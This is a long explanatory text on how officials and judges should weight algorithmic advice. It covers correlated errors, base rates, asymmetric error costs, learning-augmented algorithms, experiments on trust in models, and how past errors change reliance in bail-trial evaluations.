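If the correlation is 0.5, the best weight is 300 ÷ 300, or 1.0. She should adopt the system's forecast and discard her own, even though her forecasts are as accurate as before. At higher correlations the formula gives a weight above 1. At 0.8, for example, the weight is 1.33, which would move her forecast past the system's, to about 67. This can improve the forecast because, when the same things mislead both of them and mislead her more, the direction in which she differs from the system suggests the direction of their shared error. Few offices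 could estimate the correlation well enough to act on that, so stopping at 1 is safer.

Correlated errors also limit how much an office can gain by asking more people. If every forecaster has a typical error of 20 and the errors of each pair have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten forecasts reduces the error to about 14.8, and adding more forecasters cannot bring it below 14.1. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) gives the formula for this and notes that a bias shared by all forecasters adds to the error as well.

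*Recursive Organization Improvement* also considers what happens when someone averages the system's answer with the judgment of a person who has already seen it. Suppose the official's error is 20 and the system's is 10, so the correct weight on the system is 0.8. If the official moves 60% of the way to the system's forecast and her manager then averages her revised figure with the system's, the final weight on the system is 0.8. If she had already moved the correct 80% of the way, the manager's averaging would raise the weight to 0.9. This adds only a small error, but neither of them could tell from the final figure how much of it came from the system.

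A single weight for every case is also a simplification. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) allows the weight to change with the case. In its ideal version, all the weight goes to the human or the algorithm, whichever has the lower error. According to the paper, people probably cannot do this.

### Private information and shared data

An official's judgment is more useful when it rests on something the system doesn't know. Suppose the system recommends giving a household a room because it puts their chance of having nowhere to sleep at 65%. The official phones the landlord, who says the family can stay until spring. If landlords say this six times as often about households that turn out to have somewhere to sleep as about those that don't, the odds fall from 65:35 to 65:210, and the chance drops to 24%. The official should then refuse the room, however good the system's record is, because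 that record doesn't reflect the phone call.

Now suppose she instead finds an eviction letter in the file, which the system has already used to produce its 65%. Such letters are twice as common among households that end up with nowhere to sleep, so adjusting for this one would raise the chance to 79%, but it would also count the same evidence twice. Her overrides are easiest to justify when she can name a fact that the system lacks, as a judge who has spoken to a defendant sometimes can.

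Shared data also affects the rule for yes-or-no decisions. The rule compares her confidence with the system's average accuracy, which works only if the system is equally accurate whether or not she feels sure. If clear letters make her confident, they probably also make the system more accurate, so she should compare her 80% with its accuracy in files with clear letters. In the extreme case from the housing table, where their errors overlapped as much as possible, she was never right when she disagreed with the system, so she had no good reason to override it, however confident she felt.

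*When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (2023) builds a theory around a medical example in which the algorithm draws on a vast amount of data and the person draws on conversations with the patient. The algorithm shortens a list of options and the person chooses from the shortlist. If the two are equally accurate and rank the options independently, a shortlist of two is guaranteed to outperform either of them alone. If the person anchors on the algorithm's ranking, the two perform much worse together. The person therefore needs both private information and a view formed from it before the system's answer influences them.

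Data pooled by Berger and colleagues suggest that human and AI errors overlap. They calculated how often a second person, who hadn't seen the AI's advice, would have been right when the AI and a first person disagreed. The second person was right 71% of the time when the AI was right and the first person wrong, but only 47% of the time when the AI was wrong and the first person right. If the AI's mistakes were unrelated to how hard a case was for people, the second person should have done at least as well in the latter cases. So when the system fails on a file, that file is probably harder than usual for the official too.

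### Why one accuracy figure can mislead

Suppose the city also buys software to find tenants who will lose their homes within a month. Of 1,000 tenants, 50 will. The software flags 80% of those 50 (its *sensitivity*) and leaves 80% of the other 950 unflagged (its *specificity*), so its accuracy is also 80%.

It flags 40 of the 50 tenants at risk, but also 190 of the 950 who are safe. Only 40 of the 230 flags are therefore true, or about 17%. This share is the *positive predictive value*, and it is the figure an official needs when a flag appears on her screen. Among the 770 tenants without a flag, 760 are safe, so the absence of a flag is right about 99% of the time. The single figure of 80% describes neither situation. (Software that never flagged anyone would be 95% accurate.)

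The rule for contrary advice leads to the same conclusion. An official who knows only the *base rate*, the 5% of tenants who lose their homes, is 95% confident that any one tenant is safe. Her confidence exceeds the software's 80% accuracy, so a flag alone shouldn't convince her that a tenant will lose their home. If the city used the same software in a building where half the tenants were about to lose their homes, 80% of its flags would be true. How much the office should rely on a flag therefore depends on the base rate where it uses the software as well as on the software's accuracy.

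People often ignore base rates when they judge probabilities, which is called *base-rate neglect*. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of breast cancer screening. If mammograms have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it. Physicians have mistaken the 80% sensitivity for the probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer.

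Von Felten and colleagues tested how base-rate neglect interacts with *class imbalance*, when some outcomes are much rarer than others in a system's training data. They had 46 people in Britain diagnose fictitious patients as having a cold, influenza or dengue fever, after telling them that colds were very common and dengue very rare. Each participant judged 60 cases with advice from each of two AI models, answering before and after seeing the advice. One model was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease, and the other on data in which about 90% of cases were dengue.

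The unbalanced model's training accuracy was 95.0%, compared with 82.8% for the balanced model. But a program that always answered "dengue" would have scored about 90% on the unbalanced model's training data. On a common set of test cases, the unbalanced model scored 73.2% and the balanced model 81.9%, so an office that chose by training accuracy would have bought the model that was less accurate on the test cases.

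The researchers then selected the advice so that each model was right in 30 of the 60 cases. Because the models made the same number of errors, any difference in reliance would come from the kinds of errors they made. With the balanced model, participants switched to right advice in 55% of the cases where their first answer was wrong, and kept 58% of their right answers when the advice was wrong. With the unbalanced model, the figures were 12% and 75%.

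Von Felten and colleagues suggest that some participants noticed the unbalanced model's systematic errors and stopped relying on it, even when it was right. With the balanced model, participants gave up a right answer 42% of the time when the advice was wrong and adopted right advice 55% of the time, so they showed a little discernment. With the unbalanced model, they gave up a right answer for wrong advice 25% of the time but adopted right advice only 12% of the time. Caution alone should have lowered both rates by similar amounts, but the rate for right advice fell much further.

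Advice from the unbalanced model also seems to have affected the answers participants gave before seeing the next recommendation. As the trials went on, they chose dengue more often in these first answers, whereas with the balanced model they chose it less often. The researchers interpret this as biased advice reinforcing base-rate neglect, although they accept that anchoring could explain part of it. The result is hard to interpret because the balanced condition contained an even mix of diseases, so a participant who acted on the statement that dengue was very rare would have got many of these cases wrong. The participants were also laypeople working with synthetic patients, and everyone received the accuracy bonus regardless of performance.

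### When one error is worse than the other

The benchmark so far treats all mistakes as equally bad, but leaving a family on the street is usually worse than giving a room to one that could have managed without it. Li and Steyvers also treat all mistakes as equally bad, and mention unequal payoffs as a possible extension.

Let *p* be the chance that a household qualifies, after taking all the evidence into account. Refusing risks the cost of a wrongful refusal with probability *p*, and granting risks the cost of a wasted room with probability 1 − *p*. The official should grant the room when

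*p* > cost of a wasted room ÷ (cost of a wasted room + cost of a wrongful refusal)

If the costs are equal, the cutoff is 50%. If a wrongful refusal is four times as bad, the cutoff is 20%.

This makes the justified level of reliance depend on which way the advice points. Return to the official who is 80% confident that a household doesn't qualify, when a system with an accuracy of 70% recommends granting the room. The household has a 37% chance of qualifying. With equal costs she should refuse, but with a cutoff of 20% she should follow the advice, although it is probably wrong. In fact, she should follow any "grant" recommendation from a system that is right more than half the time. If she is 80% confident that a household does qualify and the system recommends refusing, she should give way only if its accuracy is above about 94%. (Both figures assume that the system is equally good at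 recognising households that qualify and households that don't.)

How much an official should rely on the tenant software also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If failing to help someone who loses their home is ten times as bad as making an unnecessary visit, she should visit any tenant whose chance of losing their home is above about 9%. That chance is 17% for a flagged tenant and about 1% for an unflagged one, so she should visit every flagged tenant and no others. About five in six of those visits will turn out to be unnecessary, so a researcher who scored her decisions by accuracy would call this over-reliance.

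She also needs to know whether the system's recommendations already reflect these harms. If its designers set a cutoff of 20% because wrongful refusals are worse, a recommendation to grant may reflect a prediction of only 25%. If she then favours granting for the same reason, she counts the harm of wrongful refusals twice. If the system displays the prediction, she can avoid this by applying the cutoff herself.

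Officials and their managers may also disagree about which errors are worse. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, models a principal who can act on an algorithm's prediction herself or delegate the decision to an agent who has private information but perhaps different aims. She should delegate only if she would make the same decision knowing what the agent knows. In the housing office, what an official learns by phoning the landlord is a reason to let the official decide, unless the official cares so much more than the city about saving rooms that she would refuse families the city would want to house. Xu also shows that when aims differ, requiring a human in the loop or the most accurate algorithm possible can make decisions worse. This result is theoretical and doesn't show how common the problem is.

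### When nobody knows the accuracy

All of these calculations need an estimate of *a*, but a newly installed system may have no record, and an old one may be working on a population that has changed. Computer scientists have studied *learning-augmented algorithms*, which use predictions of unknown accuracy, since an influential 2018 paper by Lykouris and Vassilvitskii. *Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance* (2026) describes their aim as doing better than ordinary methods when a prediction is accurate and still guaranteeing a certain level of performance when it isn't.

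The standard example is the *ski-rental problem*. A skier can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for $100, and doesn't know how many days she will ski. With perfect foresight, she would rent for a short season and buy on the first day of a long one. Without a prediction, she can rent for 99 days and buy on the hundredth, and she will never pay more than twice what she would have paid with perfect foresight. A housing office faces a similar choice when it can pay for a family's hotel room each night or take out a lease at a fixed price.

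Now suppose a system predicts the length of the season. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule by Purohit and colleagues that uses a *trust parameter*, λ, between 0 and 1. A smaller λ means more trust. If the prediction is 100 days or more, the skier buys on day 100λ. If it is shorter, she waits until day 100/λ to buy. The rule limits her total cost to a multiple of what she would pay with perfect foresight. That multiple is at most 1 + λ when the prediction is exact (the rule's *consistency*) and at most 1 + 1/λ however wrong the prediction is (its *robustness*).

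| λ | Day of purchase if the prediction is long | Day of purchase if the prediction is short | Consistency | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no trust) | 100 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 200 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 11 |

Suppose the prediction is for a long season. With λ at 0.5, she rents for 49 days and then buys, paying 149 in total. With λ at 0.1, she rents for nine days and then buys, paying 109. If the season really is long, the extra trust in the prediction saves her 40. But if the snow melts on the tenth day, she has paid 109, whereas with λ at 0.5 she would have paid only 10 in rent, the least possible. When the purchase price is large, no deterministic rule can do substantially better on both guarantees at once.

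This approach is useful to a human decision-maker because it lets her limit the damage from bad advice without knowing how likely it is. The skier does so by delaying the step she can't undo. An official who has to grant or refuse a room today can't delay, but she can limit how often she follows the advice. Zhao and colleagues describe a version in which the algorithm follows the prediction with probability 1 − λ and otherwise ignores it. In the housing office, the official would follow advice that contradicts her own judgment with probability *r* = 1 − λ. If she gets 70 of 100 files right alone and sets *r* at 0.2, she will get an average of 76 right if the advice is always right and 56 if it is always wrong. With *r* at 0.8, the range is from 14 to 94.

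She can't choose λ from the guarantees alone. If the two skiers' season will be either long, as predicted, or exactly ten days, the more trusting skier does better on average only if the chance of a long season is above about 71%. To choose between their strategies, she therefore has to estimate how likely the prediction is to be right, which is the information she didn't have. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Angelopoulos, Dürr and Melidi, 2025) finds that if she has no confidence at all in the prediction, the best choice by one of its measures is the ordinary rule that ignores it.

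The two guarantees also describe only perfect and arbitrarily bad predictions, whereas most predictions are slightly wrong. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Benomar and Perchet, 2025) shows that, for some problems, an algorithm with the best possible pair of guarantees can be *brittle*, meaning that a tiny prediction error reduces its performance to the worst-case bound. The ski-rental rule is less sensitive to small errors. With λ at 0.5, a skier who receives a prediction of 100 days for a 90-day season pays about 1.7 times the ideal cost, well below the limit of 3. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the worst-case approach by letting the user specify which prediction errors matter most, or how averse she is to bad outcomes. A city could use this to express its willingness to accept a higher average cost to avoid leaving any family outside.

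The algorithm's λ also stays the same whatever the official learns from a phone call about a particular household, and she has to choose it before she can see how wrong the prediction is. Zhao and colleagues note that adjusting λ along the way would require an observable sign of the error and a separate proof that the guarantees still hold. An official who sees the system make a mistake may trust it less the next day, with no guarantee that the change is an improvement.

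## How people's trust responds to accuracy and errors

The housing official can base her trust, *t*, on the accuracy figure the supplier quotes, on seeing some of the advice turn out right or wrong, on how often the advice matches answers she is sure of, and on the opinions about computers she held before the system arrived. Experiments have shown that all four affect how people treat advice, though not always in proportion to how informative they are about the system.

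### Stated and observed accuracy

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach asked 1,994 online workers to predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. Each participant made 40 predictions and could revise each one after seeing a model's prediction. Some read that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data, and others read nothing about its accuracy. The model gave everyone the same answers, so only the stated accuracy differed. Halfway through, participants saw their own score and the model's, which was always 80%.

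Before that screen, participants switched to the model's answer more often if they had read a high figure. The figure explained about 6% of the variation in switching. Those who had read 60%, 70% or no figure switched about equally often, as did those who had read 90% or 95%, and most of the difference was between these two groups. After the screen, the stated figure explained only 1.4% of the variation. Participants' ratings of their trust followed the same pattern. Paying for correct answers made no detectable difference, but the bonus was ten cents an answer, so this is weak evidence about decisions with serious consequences.

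Agreement with the model rose in every group after the screen, even among participants who had read that it was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%. Yin and colleagues suggest that people compared the model's score with their own. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done at least as well as the model, so almost everyone learned that it was better at the task than they were. The effect seems to weaken when the model falls far enough short of its stated accuracy. In a second experiment, some participants read 90% and then saw 55%, and those who had scored below 55% did not follow the model significantly more afterwards.

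A third experiment, with 1,042 people, varied the accuracy that participants observed. The model was right in 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 cases, then gave everyone the same answers in the last 20. Seeing higher accuracy led people to switch to the model's answer more often, whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90%. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) told 466 people doing the same kind of task that a model had been right either 50% or 80% of the time so far. The higher figure raised later switching by about a third of a standard deviation.

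It is debatable whether people should give 20 cases so much weight. The 95% figure came from a test on 500 speed daters, in which the model got 475 right. Adding 16 right out of 20 gives 491 out of 520, or 94%, so a person who thought both records measured the same ability should barely have lowered her estimate of the model's accuracy. But a model that really is 95% accurate makes four or more mistakes in 20 cases less than 2% of the time, so a participant could reasonably have suspected that the earlier test didn't apply to the new cases. That suspicion is often justified when an office buys software that its developers tested somewhere else.

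*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) also examined the confidence a model reports in its answers. *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information* (Cillo, Sessa and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from algorithms, human experts and "human-in-the-loop" systems, which combine an algorithm's output with human judgment. Participants expected the combined systems to be the most accurate, but didn't use their advice more than advice from the other sources. When Cillo and colleagues stated each source's accuracy, people used advice from every source more, and used the more accurate sources most.

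### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

An official who has no accuracy figure and never learns the outcomes can still see whether the system agrees with her. Agreement is useful evidence of the system's accuracy if she is usually right when she feels sure. If she is right in 90% of the files where she feels confident, and her errors are independent of the system's, a system that is 80% accurate will agree with her in 74% of those files, and one that is 60% accurate in 58%. In files where she is only guessing, both will agree with her half the time, so she can't use agreement to judge accuracy.

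Lu and Yin tested whether people use this cue, again with speed-dating predictions. They picked 20 cases in which people in a pilot study had felt confident and mostly given the same answer. They made three versions of a model, which agreed with the majority's answer in 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases. All three versions were right 70% of the time, and the 301 participants received no feedback. In ten later cases, chosen because people felt unsure about them, every version gave the same answers. Participants who had worked with the 100% version switched to its answers more often than those who had worked with the 40% version, by about half a standard deviation. They also thought it was more accurate, and they agreed with it more in the later cases even when it was wrong.

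The cue failed because the majority was confidently wrong in six of the 20 cases. The version that always agreed with the majority made the same six mistakes, so it could not have corrected any of them. The version that agreed least was right in those six cases and wrong in six others. It was just as accurate, and much more useful to anyone who could tell when to follow it, but participants relied on it least.

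After the 466 participants in the second experiment saw the model's overall accuracy, its earlier agreement with them no longer significantly affected how much they relied on it. When accuracy was high, participants seemed to rely slightly less on the version that had agreed with them more, although this difference could be due to chance. Lu and Yin suggest that people who keep disagreeing with a model and then learn that it was right 80% of the time may start to doubt their own judgment.

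A third experiment varied how confident people were when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Confident disagreements reduced reliance, but only if people had also been confident in most of the answers on which they agreed with the model. This result is weaker than the others because the groups differed in how often they agreed with the model. The analysis excluded 94 of the 402 participants to even out the agreement rates, and the remaining groups may differ in other ways.

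### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two well-known papers seem to reach opposite conclusions about what people think of algorithms in general. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people give more weight to advice when they think it comes from an algorithm.

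In the first study by Dietvorst and colleagues, 361 people predicted how well business school applicants would do compared with their classmates. Some participants first saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model along with the true results, some made 15 forecasts themselves and saw how accurate they were, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid according to the model's next ten forecasts or their own. The model was the better choice because its forecasts missed by 22 percentile points on average, compared with 27 for the participants' forecasts.

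People who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to choose it. They also had less confidence in it, averaging about 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 among those who had skipped the first stage, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. Seeing their own, larger errors did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves. The pattern held when participants chose between the model and another person's forecasts, so pride alone does not explain it. It also held in a task about airline passengers, in which the model's errors were about half the size of the participants'. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet they were still among the least likely to choose it.

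Logg and colleagues asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them an estimate of 163 pounds (the true weight was 164), and let them revise their guess. The estimate was the average of 415 earlier guesses, so the researchers could truthfully describe it as either an algorithm's output or the average estimate of other people. On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the estimate if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they thought it came from people, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. Since the estimate was the same, the difference must have come from what participants already believed about algorithms.

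The two findings are compatible once we ask what participants had seen.

| Experiment | What people knew about the algorithm's performance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Logg and colleagues, weight guesses | Nothing | They gave its advice more weight than the same advice from people |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, groups that had not seen the model | Nothing | They chose the model more often than a human |
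| Dietvorst and colleagues, groups that had seen the model | The error of each of 10 or 15 forecasts | They mostly chose the human |
| Yin and colleagues, first experiment | A total score of 80%, next to their own score | They followed the model more than before |

The results in the first two rows are consistent. People who haven't seen an algorithm fail tend to favour it, at least for questions with a factual answer. Logg and colleagues point out the result in the second row, and complain that other researchers cite the aversion paper as proof of a general dislike of algorithms.

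The last two rows are harder to reconcile, because in both cases people learned that the algorithm was imperfect. One possible reason is that people can easily compare a single total with their own lower score, whereas a series of visible misses draws their attention to each failure. The choices also differed, since the speed-dating participants could accept or reject each answer, while those forecasting students' results had to commit to one forecaster for all ten paid forecasts. No single experiment has varied all of these, so it isn't clear which matters most.

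Seeing errors doesn't explain every result either. Logg and colleagues cite work by Dijkstra in which people still preferred advice from an expert system after seeing it make mistakes. They also cite a study by Promberger and Baron in which people imagining themselves as patients followed a doctor's recommendation more often than a computer's, without having seen the computer fail. Logg and Schlund propose, in a preprint cited by Cillo and colleagues, that people respond differently to hypothetical questions than when they make real judgments. That could explain the result with imagined patients, but not why other participants turned down the better forecaster with their own bonus at stake.

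In later experiments by Logg and colleagues, the preference for algorithms weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals who regularly made forecasts also gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, which made them less accurate. Judges and senior caseworkers, who are also experienced at their tasks, have more in common with these professionals than with someone guessing a stranger's weight.

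### Updating a belief one case at a time

A stronger reaction to errors than to successes is not necessarily a prejudice against machines. Suppose the official starts with no idea how accurate the system is, and treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely. If she updates this belief by the rules of probability, her trust after some number of cases is

*t* = (number right + 1) ÷ (number of cases + 2)

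Before she has seen any cases, her trust, *t*, is 50%. After ten pieces of advice, eight right and two wrong, it is 9 ÷ 12, or 75%. If the next piece of advice is wrong, her trust falls by about six points, to 9 ÷ 13, or 69%. If it is right, her trust rises by only about two points, to 10 ÷ 13, or 77%.

She expected the advice to be right, so she learned more from an error than she would have from a success, and her reaction shows no bias. The more she trusts a system, the more one failure should lower her trust compared with how much one success would raise it. If her trust starts at *t*, the ratio of the fall to the rise is *t* ÷ (1 − *t*), which is 3 when her trust is 75% and 9 when it is 90%. If people expect machines to be more accurate than humans, the same mistake should reduce their trust in a machine more than their trust in a human.

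This accounts for some of what Dietvorst and colleagues found, since people who hadn't seen any forecasts were somewhat more confident in the model than in themselves. It can't account for all of it, because people who had seen the model perform mostly chose the human even though they were about equally confident in both. Those who had seen both sets of forecasts also had direct evidence that the model's errors were usually smaller, so their preference for the human looks like real aversion.

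The size of the fall also depends on how much evidence the official already had. Suppose she has a credible report that the system was right in 400 of 500 similar cases. Adding these to the ten she saw herself puts her trust at 79.9%, and the extra error lowers it only to 79.7%. An official whose trust drops six points after one mistake is ignoring the report, which is reasonable only if she thinks the 500 cases were nothing like hers.

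Small changes in trust can change decisions. An official who is 72% sure of her own answer would have followed contrary advice before the extra error, but now she rejects it. That is the wrong policy if the system's real accuracy is 80%. A system with that accuracy has about a 38% chance of making at least three mistakes in its first 11 cases, so this will happen often. If she keeps seeing outcomes, later cases will probably correct her estimate of the system's accuracy.

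The official learns more about the system when it misreads an easy file than when it misreads one that anyone would have got wrong, but the formula treats all errors as equally informative. If the system misreads a clear eviction notice, she has reason to doubt its advice on other simple files.

### Trust as a hidden state

People may move between states of trust rather than keep a running count of right and wrong advice. *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li, Lu and Yin, AAAI 2023) treats trust as a hidden state, one that can't be observed directly. Its hidden Markov model uses people's decisions to estimate the probability of starting in each trust state, of moving between states after each case, and of accepting the advice in each state.

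To see how this works, imagine three states, low, medium and high, in which the official accepts 30%, 60% and 90% of the advice. She is in the high state when the system makes a mistake. Suppose the mistake leaves her with a 70% chance of staying there, a 25% chance of dropping to medium and a 5% chance of dropping to low. Her chance of accepting the next piece of advice is then

0.70 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.795

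or about 80%, down from 90%. In this model, an individual official either stays where she was or changes abruptly, so two people who have seen exactly the same record can end up with different levels of trust. In the counting model, two people who start with the same beliefs and see the same record must end up with the same *t*.

Li and colleagues fitted their model to the decisions of 245 people, who each read 20 short profiles and judged whether the person described earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI's advice was right in 15 of the 20 cases, and participants learned the correct answer after each one. A version of the model with three states fitted best. It was better than several rival models at predicting the decisions of people whose data had not been used to fit it. In one of those rivals, people estimate the AI's accuracy from past cases, giving older cases less weight, and then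 weigh the benefits and drawbacks of accepting its advice.

The comparison with that rival was uneven because the hidden-state model could also use participants' demographic details and the features of each profile, whereas the rival estimated accuracy only from the AI's past results. But other models with the same extra information also did worse than the hidden-state model, so the information can't fully explain its better performance.

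The fitted model partly agrees with the counting model. People in the high state were about 15 percentage points more likely to stay there after accepting correct advice than after accepting wrong advice, and those in the medium state were about 12 points less likely to fall to low. But people in the low state were 23 points less likely to move up to medium after accepting correct advice, which no simple count would predict. Higher penalties for mistakes made trust slightly more stable.

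Li and colleagues labelled these states low, medium and high according to how often people in them accepted advice, so "trust" here means whatever unobserved factor helps predict acceptance. They didn't ask participants how accurate they thought the AI was. Participants also saw the advice before answering, so acceptance includes cases where they simply agreed with it. The model is useful for predicting what people will do, but it can't show whether their trust matches the system's accuracy.

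### Outcomes that nobody sees

Both models assume that the person finds out whether the advice was right. Li and colleagues warn that theirs may not work without immediate feedback, and officials often get feedback late or never. Lu and Yin give the example of college admissions. It takes years to learn how an admitted student does, and nobody can learn how a rejected applicant would have done.

Bail decisions have the same problem. A judge finds out whether a defendant will come back to court only by releasing them, so the judge never learns whether detaining someone was necessary.

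Suppose a system recommends releasing 60 of 100 defendants and detaining the other 40 because it predicts they would miss court. The judge follows every recommendation. Of the 60 she releases, 51 return and nine don't, so the advice appears to be right 85% of the time. If 24 of the 40 detained defendants would also have returned, the system's real accuracy is only 67% (51 + 16 correct predictions out of 100). If none of them would have returned, it is 91%, and if all of them would have, it is 51%. The judge sees the same outcomes in all three cases, so she can't tell them apart by paying closer attention.

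The judge's feedback is also one-sided, because the only mistakes she sees are releases that went wrong. She can learn from them to distrust advice to release people, but she can't learn to distrust advice to detain them as long as she follows it. If each missed court date makes her detain more people, she will also see fewer outcomes that could change her mind. The housing office may be more likely to notice when it wrongly refuses a family than when it houses one that didn't need the room, since the refused family may come back in a worse state.

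When the judge overrides the system, she gets some of the missing information, but not from a fair sample. Suppose the system recommends detaining 40 defendants, and she releases ten of them because their lawyers have given her good reasons to expect them back. Nine return. She might conclude that the system is wrong in 90% of the cases where it recommends detention. But if 24 of the 40 would have returned, the true figure is 60%, and among the 30 she kept in jail it is 50%. She saw a higher figure because she had released the defendants most likely to return.

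When people cannot see outcomes, a system's agreement with their own judgment is one of the few cues they have to its accuracy, and Lu and Yin found that people relied on it in this situation. If a judge is wrongly sure that defendants without a fixed address will not return to court, a system that makes the same mistake will seem accurate to her. She will detain these defendants, as the system recommends, and they will have no chance to show that they would have returned.

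## A model in which past errors lower the chance of following advice

People who see a system make mistakes often follow it less afterwards. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) express this tendency as an equation for the probability that a judge follows advice in her next case, given the cases she has already seen. They use it to argue that the usual way of testing such systems can give misleading results, because each case may change how the judge treats later ones.

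### The decision rule

In the model, the judge has a *default decision* for every case, which is the one she would make without the system. A rule turns the system's prediction into a *recommended decision*. If the judge doesn't see the advice, or if it matches her default, she makes her default decision. If she sees advice that differs from her default, she follows it with probability *J* and otherwise keeps her default.

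Raji and Liu call *J* the judge's *responsiveness*. If *J* stays at 0.7 over many disagreements, she will adopt the advice in about 70% of them, so her reliance, *r*, will also be about 0.7. But *r* is a share counted afterwards, while *J* applies to a single case and can change before the next one. According to Raji and Liu, most earlier work treated responsiveness as a fixed trait of the judge. In their model, it also depends on the trial designer's choices, such as how often the judge sees advice.

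### How errors lower responsiveness

In the *low-trust* version of the model, the judge finds out after each case whether the prediction was right. Her responsiveness in the next case is

*J* = *J*₀ − *c* × (wrong predictions seen so far ÷ cases so far)

Here *J*₀ is her baseline, the value of *J* when she has seen no errors. The slope *c* sets how strongly errors affect her (in this section *c* no longer stands for a person's confidence). Raji and Liu also allow curves, but they use the straight line in their proofs.

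Suppose *J*₀ is 0.8 and *c* is 0.5. If the first prediction is wrong, the average error is 1 and *J* drops to 0.30 for the second case. As cases accumulate, the average approaches the system's true error rate, so *J* settles at 0.70 (0.8 − 0.5 × 0.2) if 20% of the advice is wrong and at 0.57 if 46% is wrong.

These figures are for a judge who sees advice in every case. If she sees it in only half, the formula still divides by all the cases, so a case without advice counts the same as a case with correct advice. The error rate in the formula then falls from 46% to 23%, and *J* settles at about 0.69.

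The equation doesn't include the judge's own accuracy, so *J* can settle at a level that is wrong for her. Suppose she is right in 70% of cases on her own. If the system is right in 54%, she would do best to ignore it, but *J* settles at 0.57 and she is right in only about 61%. If the system is right in 80%, she would do best to follow it every time, but its errors have lowered *J* to 0.70 and she is right in 77%. *J* is higher for the more accurate system, as it should be, but it isn't at the best level in either case.

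### Exposure and workload

Two other versions of the model leave errors out. In the *treatment-exposure* version, *J* rises as the judge sees advice more often:

*J* = *J*₀ + *c* × (cases with advice so far ÷ cases so far)

The reasoning is that people like to decide consistently. A judge who gets a risk score in one case out of ten may ignore it to treat all defendants alike, whereas a judge who always gets one can make it part of her routine.

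In the *capacity-constraint* version, *J* falls as the judge sees more "high-risk" predictions:

*J* = *J*₀ − *c* × (high-risk predictions seen so far ÷ cases so far)

A hospital team that can give only a few patients extra attention can't act on every flag from a system that flags half the ward, even if all the flags are right. Raji and Liu acknowledge that the evidence is mixed, since some studies find that people under pressure rely on advice more because they lack time to think for themselves.

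*J* can also change all at once. In one form of the exposure version, the judge follows all contrary advice if the share of her cases with advice exceeds a threshold, and none otherwise. If the threshold is 60%, a long trial that showed advice in half the cases would find almost no effect, even though showing it in every case would make her follow all of it.

### Interference between cases

Most trials of such systems randomise by case. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge received a printed risk assessment only for defendants with even case numbers. The analysis covers 1,891 cases. Comparing cases with and without the assessment gives its effect only if there is *no interference*, meaning that showing the assessment in one case doesn't affect decisions in others.

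All three versions of the model break this assumption. One example is a defendant whom the judge would detain by default but the system recommends releasing. In the low-trust example, *J* is 0.8 if the judge's earlier cases came without advice, and 0.57 if they all came with advice and 46% of it was wrong. The defendant's chance of release is 23 percentage points lower in the second case because of mistakes about other people. Raji and Liu prove the general result, which requires only that *J* rises or falls with earlier exposure to advice and that the judge and the system sometimes disagree.

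Imai and colleagues tested for interference by checking whether the judge's decisions depended on how many defendants had come with an assessment on the previous hearing day. They found no sign of it (p = 0.71), but warned that the test was weak. It had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the odds of a harsher decision were about 2.7 times as high after a day when all defendants had assessments as after a day when none did.

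Raji and Liu make a different objection, that the test could miss the interference even in a much larger sample. In their model, *J* depends on the judge's average exposure over all her past cases. That average stayed close to one half throughout the trial, and one day with more assessments than usual would barely change it. When they looked at the data, they found that the judge agreed with the system in 70.1% of the cases where she saw the assessment, averaged over days, and that this rate was somewhat higher on days when she saw it more often (a correlation of 0.26). They call this far from conclusive, and the daily rates are also very noisy, with only about seven cases a day.

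### What a trial would measure

Raji and Liu compare two trials, each with two identical judges who hear equal numbers of cases. In the first trial, both judges see advice in a random half of their cases. In the second, one judge sees advice in all her cases and the other judge sees none. Both trials show advice in half of all cases, but only the second has a judge working as she would if the court fully adopted the system.

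Let *g* be the gap between the detention rate the system recommends and the judges' default rate. If the system would detain 50% of defendants and the judges would detain 30%, *g* is 0.2. Showing the advice closes a share *J* of this gap, so the measured effect on the detention rate is *g* × *J*.

In the exposure version, *J* averages *J*₀ + *c*/2 when each judge sees advice in half her cases, and *J*₀ + *c* when a judge always sees it. The measured effects are *g*(*J*₀ + *c*/2) and *g*(*J*₀ + *c*), which differ by *cg*/2 (Raji and Liu, Proposition 5.3). Randomising by case therefore underestimates the effect of full adoption.

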